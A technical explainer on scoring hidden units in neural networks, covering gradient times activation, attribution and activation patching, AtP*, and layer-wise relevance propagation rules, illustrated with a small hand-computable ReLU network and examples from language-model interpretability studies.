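# Relevance propagation and gradient scores for hidden units in neural networks

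## What it means to score a hidden unit

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, and the parts that compute them are its hidden units. Several methods give each hidden unit a numerical score for how much it contributed to one particular output. The best known are gradient times activation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and neuron conductance. Researchers developed the last three between 2015 and 2018, mostly on networks that classified images, DNA sequences or short texts. Researchers now use similar scores to find the units behind a given behaviour in large language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, in this way. On their benchmark, about 200 neurons accounted almost fully for the model's choice between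 a singular and a plural verb.

### One number per unit, input and output

A score describes how one unit affects one output, chosen beforehand by the researcher, on one input. The same unit gets a new score if the researcher uses another photograph or replaces the label "cat" with "dog". The chosen output is usually a logit, the raw number that a network computes for a label or word before converting these numbers to probabilities. It can also be the difference between two logits. Arora and colleagues, for example, subtracted the logit of the wrong verb form from that of the correct one. The score is positive if the unit raised the chosen output and negative if the unit lowered it.

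The definition of a unit varies slightly. In a plain network, it is a neuron. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of an image. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) treats the whole filter as the unit and adds up its scores over all positions. A language model reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its neurons has a separate activation at every token. Arora and colleagues count each of these activations as a separate unit.

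Most work on attribution scores parts of the input, such as pixels, to locate the evidence for a prediction. Scoring a hidden unit shows which step of the computation carried that evidence. The score measures how much the unit matters to a prediction, which is different from what the unit detects. For example, Dhamdhere and colleagues found a filter in an image classifier that highlights glare, and that description would still hold for photographs in which glare did not affect the label. The usual way to get such descriptions is to adjust an image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible, and they point out that this does not show how much the unit matters to any prediction.

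### Layers, slopes and paths

Unit $j$ takes the activations $a_i$ of the units that feed it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ji}$ and adds a bias $b_j$. The result is its pre-activation $z_j$, and a nonlinear function $f$ turns this into the unit's own activation:

$$z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i+b_j,\qquad a_j=f(z_j).$$

The only nonlinearity needed for now is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Computing every layer in order, from input to output, is a forward pass. Here is a network small enough to run by hand:

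$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad F=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1-h_2).$$

At the input $x=2$, the two hidden units have activations $h_1=2$ and $h_2=1$. The last ReLU then receives $1-2-1=-2$ and returns 0, so $F=1$. The output can also be written as $F=\min(1,\,h_1+h_2)$, which grows with the sum of the two units until it reaches 1 and is flat after that. The flat stretch comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced DeepLIFT and has two inputs feeding the same kind of capped sum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-variable version, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, also at $x=2$.

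The derivative of $F$ with respect to a unit measures how the output responds to a very small change in that unit's activation. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a sum over all the paths $p$ that lead from the unit to the output:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}=\sum_{p}\Big(\prod_{w\,\in\,p} w\Big)\Big(\prod_{z\,\in\,p} f'(z)\Big).$$

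Each path contributes the product of its weights and its slopes, where a slope is the factor applied at a nonlinearity on the path. In ordinary backpropagation, the slope is the derivative $f'(z)$. For a ReLU, this derivative is 1 when the pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative, so every path through an inactive ReLU contributes zero.

The small network has two paths from $x$ to $F$, one through $h_1$ and one through $h_2$. The weights along each path are $1$, $-1$ and $-1$, so their product is 1. At $x=0.25$, $h_2$ is off and the other two ReLUs are on, so the path through $h_1$ contributes 1, the path through $h_2$ contributes 0, and the derivative is 1. At $x=2$, both hidden units are on but the last ReLU is off, so both paths contribute 0 and the derivative is 0.

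The number of paths grows very fast with depth, which is why backpropagation never lists them. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. The derivative for a unit is the sum, over the units it feeds, of weight times slope times the derivative already found there:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}=\sum_j w_{ji}\,f'(z_j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}.$$

One such backward pass gives the derivative for every unit in the network. The path formula assumes that no layer multiplies one activation by another, but the attention layers and gates in language models do.

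### Baselines and completeness

Saying that a unit contributed to an output implies a comparison with another case. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. In a network, a baseline input, such as an all-black image or a vector of zeros in place of a word's numerical code, represents the absence of the cause. The researcher has to choose the baseline, because the network does not determine it. Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence itself.

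A forward pass on the baseline input gives every hidden unit a baseline activation. In the small network, the baseline input is $x=0$, where $h_1$, $h_2$ and $F$ are all 0, so setting a hidden unit to zero is the same as setting it to its baseline. If $h_2$ were $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, its baseline activation would be 1, and setting it to zero would no longer set it to its baseline.

Many of the methods aim for completeness: the scores in a layer sum to the output, or to the difference between the output and the baseline output. For the small network this requires

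$$s_1+s_2=F(2)-F(0)=1,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The property goes by other names too. It is "summation-to-delta" in the DeepLIFT paper and "conservation" in work on LRP, which goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. (Confusingly, Arora and colleagues also use "completeness" for a test of a set of units, in which ablating the set should do as much damage as ablating everything. A perfect result on that test is 0.) The sum runs over one layer at a time, since adding up several layers would count the same output more than once. The units in the sum must also suffice to compute the output between them. If some connections skip the layer, its units alone need not account for everything.

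Completeness is a fairly weak demand. Scores of 1 and 0 satisfy it here, and so do ½ and ½, or 5 and −4. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier. If two terms, 3 and −1, add up to an output of 2, the natural scores are 3 and −1. Dividing the output in proportion to the terms' absolute values gives 1.5 and 0.5, which also sum to 2, but the second score is positive even though its term lowered the output. They conclude that conservation alone does not make a decomposition unique or meaningful, and define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results.

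### Changing the units directly

Ablation is a more direct test of whether a unit matters. It sets the unit to a fixed value, runs the network again and measures the change in the output. The value may be zero, the unit's mean over a dataset, or its activation on the baseline input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) used the baseline activation in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) find the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

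Activation patching replaces the unit's activation with the one it has on another input. If $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the other one, the effect of unit $n$ is

$$I(n)=F\big(x \mid n\leftarrow n(x')\big)-F(x),$$

where the arrow means that the researcher overwrites the unit during the run and lets the rest of the network carry on from there. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with a language model. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt, with one activation copied over from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

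The direction of copying matters more than one might expect. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that overwriting part of the original run tests whether an activation was necessary for the behaviour. Copying an activation from the original run into the altered one tests whether it was sufficient to restore it. The small network shows how far apart the answers can be:

| Input | Change | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $F$ |
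|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=2$ | none | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $x=2$ | $h_1$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x=2$ | $h_2$ set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $x=2$ | both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x=0$ | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x=0$ | $h_1$ set to 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $x=0$ | $h_2$ set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating either unit alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes the whole output. Starting from the baseline, restoring either unit alone brings back the whole output. The individual effects therefore add up to 0 for ablation and 2 for restoration, while completeness requires a sum of 1. No pair of scores can match all three sums. The 2018 paper on neuron importance states more generally that complete scores sum to the effect of ablating every neuron in the layer, but that this equality fails for a subset.

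Large models contain similar redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda liken it to an OR gate and point to "backup heads" in language models, which are attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that take over when a researcher disables another head. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Something similar happens with inputs. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares, the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

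### Why backward methods exist

Every intervention needs its own forward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate how many passes this takes for Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model. A 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations, so patching each one takes 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts. Testing all pairs of units, to catch redundancy like that of $h_1$ and $h_2$, would take more than $10^{18}$ passes.

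A backward method scores every unit at once. Attribution patching, for instance, estimates the result of activation patching by multiplying the difference in activation by the gradient, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a neuron scores high on this product only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the output is sensitive to that difference. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write that researchers usually screen the whole network with an estimate that takes little compute, then intervene directly on only a short list of candidates. They also warn that the estimate can be unreliable when the later layers are strongly nonlinear.

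Many backward methods were first built to score inputs, but they need little change to score hidden units. A pass that goes layer by layer from the output to the input reaches the hidden layers first, so the researcher can stop it there. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) note this for LRP in *RelP*.

Gradient times activation multiplies a unit's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. LRP starts from the output value and divides each unit's score among the units that feed it, according to how much each contributed. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but divides the difference between the output and the output for a baseline input. Neuron conductance moves the input gradually from the baseline to its actual value and adds up the change in output that passes through the unit. This takes several passes instead of one.

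If two of these methods give $h_1$ and $h_2$ different scores, either method may not be wrong, since the table above gives no single right answer to check them against. If two of them turn out to be the same calculation in different notation, their agreement is no evidence that the shared answer is right. In either case, it is unclear what we have learned about which units matter.

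## Gradient times activation

For a unit with activation $a_i$, gradient times activation is the product

$$s_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

It estimates what zero ablation would do. Suppose a researcher sets the unit to 0 and leaves the rest of its layer alone. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the current slope as a straight line, predicts the new output:

$$F(x\mid a_i\leftarrow 0)\;\approx\;F(x)+(0-a_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\;=\;F(x)-s_i.$$

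The score is therefore the predicted drop in the output. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives the same interpretation of gradient times input, which is this product at the input layer.

The exact drop is $a_i$ times the average slope between 0 and $a_i$, while the score uses only the slope at $a_i$. The score equals the drop if the output changes linearly with $a_i$ over that interval, which holds in a ReLU network as long as no later ReLU switches on or off along the way. In the small network at $x=0.25$, $h_1$ has activation 0.25 and derivative 1, so its score is 0.25. This matches the exact drop, since setting $h_1$ to zero lowers $F$ from 0.25 to 0.

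### Why the activation is in the formula

The raw gradient depends on the scale of a unit's activation, and that scale is arbitrary. Take a ReLU unit, double its incoming weights and its bias, and halve its outgoing weights. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the activation doubles, and every later unit receives the same number as before. The network computes the same function, but the derivative with respect to this unit has halved. A researcher who ranked units by gradient could push this one down the list without changing anything the network does, and ranking by activation would push it up. The product stays the same:

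$$2a_i\cdot\tfrac12\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}=a_i\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}.$$

The gradient is also needed because it supplies the sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that a ReLU's activation is never negative, so the activation alone cannot show whether the unit raised or lowered the output.

Other rewritings do change the score. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$, so one can replace a sigmoid unit with a tanh unit and adjust the surrounding weights and biases to keep the network's function the same. But at $z=0$ the sigmoid unit has activation 0.5 and usually a nonzero score, while the tanh unit has activation 0 and a score of 0. The score changes because gradient times activation uses an activation of 0 as its baseline, and this rewriting, unlike rescaling, moves the zero point.

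### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces that zero with the unit's activation on a second input $x'$. The formula estimates the effect $I(n)$ of activation patching:

$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}.$$

If $n(x')$ is 0, this equals $-s_i$. The sign flips because $I$ measures the change in the output, while $s_i$ measures the drop. For a component with many coordinates, such as an attention head, the researcher multiplies coordinate by coordinate and sums the products. Nanda proposed the method for language models in *Attribution Patching*, and Kramár and colleagues trace the same approximation to earlier work on pruning networks.

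The two forward passes record the activations on $x$ and $x'$, and the backward pass collects the gradients on $x$. Each score then takes only a subtraction and a multiplication. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, he estimates that the method is about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position. The version that uses zeros in place of the activations on $x'$ doesn't need a second prompt. Nanda applies it to attention weights, but warns that it loses the controlled comparison. Components that merely detect that a name should come next mostly cancel out only when there are two prompts that differ just in the name.

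Because the estimate is linear, the score of a layer is the sum of the scores of its neurons or heads. Nanda notes that scores from different layers cannot be added in this way. The gradient for a head in layer 7 already includes the routes that pass through layer 8, so adding the score of a layer-8 head would count the routes through that head twice. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the same approximation to score connections between components.

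### When the scores add up to the output

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times activation is complete. Let $g$ be the part of the network after the chosen layer, so that $F=g(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. If every activation in the layer grows by a factor $c>0$, every later weighted sum grows by $c$, and so does every later ReLU. The output therefore grows by $c$ as well:

$$g(c\,a_1,\dots,c\,a_n)=c\,g(a_1,\dots,a_n).$$

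A function with this property is homogeneous of degree 1. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives Euler's theorem:

$$\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i}=g(a_1,\dots,a_n)=F.$$

The proof requires $g$ to be differentiable at the point in question, so it excludes points where a ReLU's input is exactly 0. Only biases after the layer matter, because the layer's activations already include the effects of earlier biases.

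Later biases break the proof, since they do not grow when the activations do. One can repair the algebra by scaling the biases $b_k$ along with the activations. The same differentiation then gives

$$\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}+\sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial b_k}=F.$$

The hidden units' scores sum to the output minus the scores of the later biases. In the small network, $F=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1-h_2)$ has two later biases, both equal to 1. At $x=0.25$ the outer bias scores 1 and the inner one −1, so they cancel and the units' scores sum to the full output of 0.25. At $x=2$ the last ReLU is off, so the inner bias and both hidden units score 0, and the outer bias accounts for the entire output of 1.

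(LRP's basic rule has the same problem. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues show that it reduces to gradient times input in piecewise linear networks if the rule counts the biases.)

### Saturation and overshoot

The scores are 0 at $x=2$ because the output has saturated, meaning it has reached a flat stretch where its derivative is 0. These scores happen to match the effect of ablating one unit at a time, since ablating either unit alone changes nothing. But at $x=1.25$, the activations are 1.25 and 0.25, the output is still 1, and both scores are still 0. Ablating $h_1$ now lowers the output by 0.75, to 0.25, even though its score is 0.

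Dhamdhere and colleagues use an even simpler case, with a single hidden unit $y=2x$ and output $\min(y,1)$. At $x=1$, $y$ is 2 and the output is 1. As $y$ rises from 0 to 2, the slope of the output with respect to $y$ is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½ and the true effect of the unit is $2\times\tfrac12=1$. Gradient times activation gives a score of 0 because the slope at $y=2$ is 0.

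The opposite error is overshoot. Here the hidden unit is $y=x$ and the output is $\max(y-1,0)$. Just past the threshold, at $y=1.01$, the output is 0.01 but the slope is already 1, so the unit scores 1.01. That is about a hundred times its true effect. The bias of −1 scores −1, which makes the total correct but doesn't help anyone who looks only at the units. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print max for min in the first example. In the second they put the input just below the threshold, where the score is actually 0.)

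Saturation is the more worrying error if researchers use the scores to shortlist units for patching. Patching the listed units will reveal any that were overrated, but it will miss units left off the list because saturation made their scores too low.

### Before and after the nonlinearity

A researcher can score a unit at its activation $a=f(z)$ or at its pre-activation $z$. By the chain rule, the second score is

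$$z\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}=z\,f'(z)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

The two scores are equal when $z f'(z)=f(z)$. For a ReLU, this holds for all $z \neq 0$, because both sides equal $z$ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

It fails for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses. At $z=-1$, GELU returns about −0.159 and its slope is about −0.083. If the output rises one for one with the activation, the unit scores −0.159 after the nonlinearity and +0.083 before it. GELU maps 0 to 0, so both scores estimate the effect of the same ablation, but they have opposite signs. The first is right because it doesn't depend on a linear approximation of GELU.

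With attribution patching, it matters whether the score is computed before or after the nonlinearity, even for a ReLU. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a ReLU that is off for the actual input but has activation 2 for the reference input. The change from 2 to 0 lowers the network's output from 0.5 to 0.1. Gradient times activation gives this unit a score of 0 both before and after the ReLU. Attribution patching multiplies the difference of 2 by the gradient if applied after the ReLU, but gives 0 if applied before it, because the ReLU's slope is 0 for the actual input. Kramár and colleagues therefore score neurons after the nonlinearity. They note that the choice affects only the estimate, not actual patching.

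### Large patches in language models

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching in the language model GPT-2 Small. His test prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Attribution patching approximated activation patching well for individual attention heads and most whole layers, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

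The residual stream is the running vector at each token to which every layer adds its output. Before a layer uses this vector, LayerNorm subtracts its mean and divides the result by its size. If we ignore the mean subtraction, this is roughly $v\mapsto v/|v|$. Multiplying $v$ by a positive number doesn't change the result, so the derivative in the direction of $v$ is 0. By the same argument as in Euler's theorem, the gradient-times-activation scores of the final residual stream sum to 0 however large the logit is.

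Patching the whole stream replaces $v$ with a quite different vector of similar length. Suppose $v=(1,0)$ and the patched vector is $(0,1)$. LayerNorm should then output $(0,1)$, but the linear estimate is $(1,1)$ because it adds the new component and can't remove the old one. Nanda had expected the estimate to be almost perfect for patches near the last layer, since so little computation remains after them, but was surprised that LayerNorm made it so inaccurate. A single head usually changes the stream by a small amount, mostly at right angles to $v$, and the estimate works well for such changes.

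Nanda suggests freezing the size $|v|$ in the backward pass, which gives exactly $(0,1)$ in the example. But freezing can also make the estimate worse. If the patch only stretches $v$ to $(1.1,0)$, the ordinary gradient correctly predicts no change and the frozen version is off by 0.1. Kramár and colleagues find that, for this simplified LayerNorm, freezing helps when the old and new vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, barring some unusual cases, and mostly hurts when they are close together. They expect it to help for whole residual streams and to be unhelpful for nearly all the smaller components they study, but they did not test this in a real model.

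The trouble with the first MLP layer (the first block of neurons, which follows the first attention layer) probably has another cause. In GPT-2 Small, as far as Nanda can tell, this layer acts as an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector. Later layers use its output where one would expect them to use the embedding. Only about 50,000 tokens are possible, and training gives no meaning to the points between "John" and "Mary", so a linear extrapolation from one token predicts the effect of the other poorly. The problem may well extend beyond this layer, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found almost no correlation between estimated and measured effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large.

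### AtP\*

AtP\*, the variant by Kramár and colleagues, aims to reduce the number of important components that attribution patching misses. It makes two changes.

One correction in AtP\* deals with saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from the tokens it can attend to, and a softmax turns the results into weights between 0 and 1. If only one key changes, the softmax behaves like a sigmoid. Suppose the patch moves the sigmoid's input from 6 to −6. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the slope at the starting point is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.03. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra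 forward passes.

The other change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can nearly cancel. For example, a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9 give a total of 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99 and reduces the estimated total to 0.01. GradDrop runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates with a small correction factor. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the full direct effect in that pass's estimate. The average is useful for ranking components, but it no longer estimates the patching effect itself.

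Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop raised the scores of a few neurons that had been badly underestimated. Of the three they highlight, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompt pairs removes much of the need for GradDrop. For neurons scored over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching.

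AtP\* may miss some important components, so the researchers patch random subsets of the components outside the top of the ranking and use the results to put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect still missing. AtP\* also did notably worse on one task when they copied activations from the original run into the altered one instead of the other way round, and they have no satisfactory explanation for this.

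## Layer-wise relevance propagation stopped at a hidden layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores each unit by its share of the output value, called the unit's relevance, $R_j$. Unlike gradient times activation, LRP doesn't estimate the effect of changing the unit.

### Dividing the output layer by layer

A unit $i$ that feeds unit $j$ contributes $z_{ij}=a_i w_{ji}$ to its pre-activation, so $z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j$. Bach and colleagues use these contributions to pass scores backwards:

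1. Run the network forwards and store every contribution.
2. Set the score of the chosen output to its value, $F$, and the scores of all other outputs to 0.
3. Divide the score of each unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions.
4. Add up the shares that each lower unit receives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next layer down, and stop at the chosen hidden layer.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

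$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j},$$

where $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the share that $j$ passes to $i$. Bach and colleagues carry on to the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the idea in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019): a neuron is relevant if it contributes to neurons that are relevant themselves. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several activations, they send the whole score to the unit with that activation.

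Once $R_j$ is fixed, its division in step 3 depends only on the contributions, whether $f$ is a ReLU or a tanh. The nonlinearity affects the result indirectly, because it determines $a_j$ and therefore how much score unit $j$ receives from above.

### Four propagation rules

Dividing in exact proportion to the contributions is called the 0-rule. Other propagation rules change the proportions. Take a unit with no bias, a score of 1 and two inputs that contribute +3 and −2. Writing $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ for the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ for their sums including the bias, the rules divide the score as follows:

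| Rule | Fraction of $R_j$ passed to $i$ | Setting | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $z_{ij}/z_j$ | none | 3, −2 |
| ε | $z_{ij}/(z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j))$ | ε = 1 | 1.5, −1 |
| γ | $(z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^+)/(z_j+\gamma z_j^+)$ | γ = 1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| αβ | $\alpha z_{ij}^+/z_j^+-\beta z_{ij}^-/z_j^-$ | α = 2, β = 1 | 2, −1 |
| αβ | same | α = 1, β = 0 | 1, 0 |

The 0-rule can produce enormous scores when contributions nearly cancel. If they were 3 and −2.99, the pre-activation would be 0.01, and a score of 1 would split into 300 and −299. Bach and colleagues introduced the ε-rule to prevent this. With ε = 0.25, the two scores shrink to about 11.5 and −11.5. However, some of the score is lost. In the table, the ε-rule's scores sum to 0.5, and the other half goes to ε. The rule keeps the ratio between the scores of a single unit's inputs, but units with large pre-activations pass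 on a larger share of their score than units with small ones. With ε = 1, a unit without a bias passes on 91% of its score if its pre-activation is 10, and only 9% if it is 0.1.

The γ-rule suppresses negative contributions gradually. For contributions of +3 and −2, setting γ to 1 doubles the +3 to 6 before dividing, so the total becomes 4 and the scores are 6/4 and −2/4. As γ grows, the scores approach 1 and 0.

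The αβ-rule divides the score separately among positive and negative contributions. Here α − β = 1, so the scores still sum to the right total as long as there are contributions of both signs. (Bach and colleagues add the two terms and require α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) With α = 1 and β = 0, also called the $z^+$-rule, negative contributions get a score of 0. This removes the large opposing scores that make a heatmap hard to read, but gives no score to an input that lowered the pre-activation by 2.

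### What the biases absorb

A bias takes a share like any other input, but it has no units below it to pass the share on to. Under the 0-rule, the units that feed $j$ receive

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j\left(1-\frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

In the small network from earlier, let $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1-h_2)$, so that $F=1-u$. At $x=2$, $u$ is 0 and the output consists entirely of its bias of 1. The factor in brackets is $1-1/1=0$, so the output bias absorbs the whole score and both hidden units get 0, as they did with gradient times activation. The other rules also give both units 0, because $u$ contributes 0 to the output and so receives no share of the score.

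Bach and colleagues mention that one can redistribute the bias's share among the inputs. Doing so here sends the full score of 1 to $u$, even though $u$ is off. The pre-activation of $u$ is −2, the sum of −2 from $h_1$, −1 from $h_2$ and a bias of 1, so the 0-rule gives 1 to $h_1$, ½ to $h_2$ and −½ to the bias. Splitting that −½ equally leaves $h_1$ with 0.75 and $h_2$ with 0.25. Splitting it in proportion to their contributions leaves ⅔ and ⅓. Both results are complete, and LRP's constraints give no reason to prefer either.

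At $x=0.25$ the rules disagree. The output is 0.25, made up of the bias of 1 and −0.75 from $u$. The 0-rule gives $u$ a score of −0.75, and $h_1$ then gets

$$\frac{-0.25}{0.75}\times(-0.75)=0.25,$$

which is exactly the effect of ablating it. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 happens to give 0.25 too. But γ = 1 gives only about 0.02, and α = 1 with β = 0 gives 0. The unit $h_1$ raises the output by suppressing $u$, which itself lowers the output. A rule that drops negative contributions can't follow this route, so it misses any hidden unit that works only in this way.

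### Mixing rules by depth

Researchers often use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer at the top and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers below to explain classifications of microscope images of tissue. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used the 0-rule in the fully connected layers of the image classifier VGG-16 and the γ-rule in its convolutional layers, with γ decaying layer by layer from 1 to 0.01.

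The usual reasoning is that the top layers should keep the signs because evidence for one class is often evidence against another. In a deep network the gradient becomes noisy, and a rule that favours positive contributions gives a smoother heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, consider these reasons rather vague. They quote advice from a 2019 overview of LRP to inspect the network's layers and ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable.

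Readability is a reasonable criterion for a heatmap, but it's less clear why it should decide which hidden units matter. Fortunately, a hidden unit's score depends only on the rules used above its layer. Two researchers who use the 0-rule in the top three layers will get the same scores for the units that feed those layers, even if they use different rules further down.

### Ranking channels and running a second pass

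*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses hidden scores to find out what a network recognized as well as where. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) begins with an ordinary LRP pass for one class. It then adds up the scores in each channel (the output of one filter) over all image positions and ranks the channels by their totals.

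A second backward pass then shows where in the image a channel's score came from. It starts from the same output, but at the chosen layer it sets the scores of all other channels to 0:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j,$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for units in the selected channel and 0 for the rest. The shares are proportional to $R_j$, so the heatmaps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap. Apart from what the biases absorb, each heatmap also sums to its channel's score. The second pass can stop early as well, at a lower hidden layer. In one photograph of a bee-eater, a channel that responded to animals on branches drew its score from lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers, among others.

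Ranking filters by score differs from ranking them by activation because an active filter can have a positive score, a negative score or none. Achtibat and colleagues studied four filters that respond to buttons or keys. On a photograph of a remote control, all four were active, but for the class "remote control" the two filters for round buttons had mostly positive scores, the filter for keyboard layouts had a negative score and the last filter had none. On a laptop, with scores computed for "laptop", the signs were almost reversed.

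They also used the ranking to choose units for ablation. A classifier's heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark, and several of the most relevant filters there detected white strokes in written characters. Setting the 20 most relevant filters to zero, one after another, showed that these filters helped the prediction but weren't decisive. One of them also contributed to "whistle", "mop" and other classes with watermarked images. But it helped the network recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web too, so removing it everywhere could do harm.

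In a user study, participants judged whether a classifier relied on a black border around the image. With CRP heatmaps and example images, they correctly spotted the reliance 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. The next best method, Grad-CAM, reached 75% and 53%. The study tested the heatmaps and examples together, so it provides little evidence about whether the channel scores are accurate.

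### Deep Taylor decomposition

There are many propagation rules to choose from. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon and colleagues proposed a theory for deriving the right one. They treat each unit's score as a function of the activations in the layer below and apply a first-order Taylor expansion to that function, one layer at a time.

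The expansion needs a root point $\tilde a$, a set of lower-layer activations at which the unit's score would be 0. Assume that the score is $R_j=c_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$ with a constant $c_j>0$. The expansion around the root point is then

$$R_j=\sum_i c_j\,w_{ji}\,(a_i-\tilde a_i),$$

and each term in the sum is the share of one input. To find a root point, one starts at the actual activations $a$ and moves in some direction $v$ until the pre-activation reaches 0. This gives

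$$\tilde a=a-\frac{z_j}{\sum_i w_{ji}v_i}\,v,\qquad R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{w_{ji}v_i}{\sum_{i'}w_{ji'}v_{i'}}\,R_j.$$

The constant has cancelled, and different directions lead to different propagation rules. Suppose that in the example with contributions +3 and −2 both activations are 1, so the weights are 3 and −2:

| Direction $v$ | Root point | Scores | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 3, −2 | 0 |
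| (2, 1) | (½, ¾) | 1.5, −0.5 | γ = 1 |
| (1, 0) | (⅔, 1) | 1, 0 | α = 1, β = 0 |
| (3, −2) | (10/13, 15/13) | 0.69, 0.31 | $w^2$ |

The $w^2$-rule uses the root point closest to the actual activations. It gives the second input a positive score, even though that input lowered the pre-activation.

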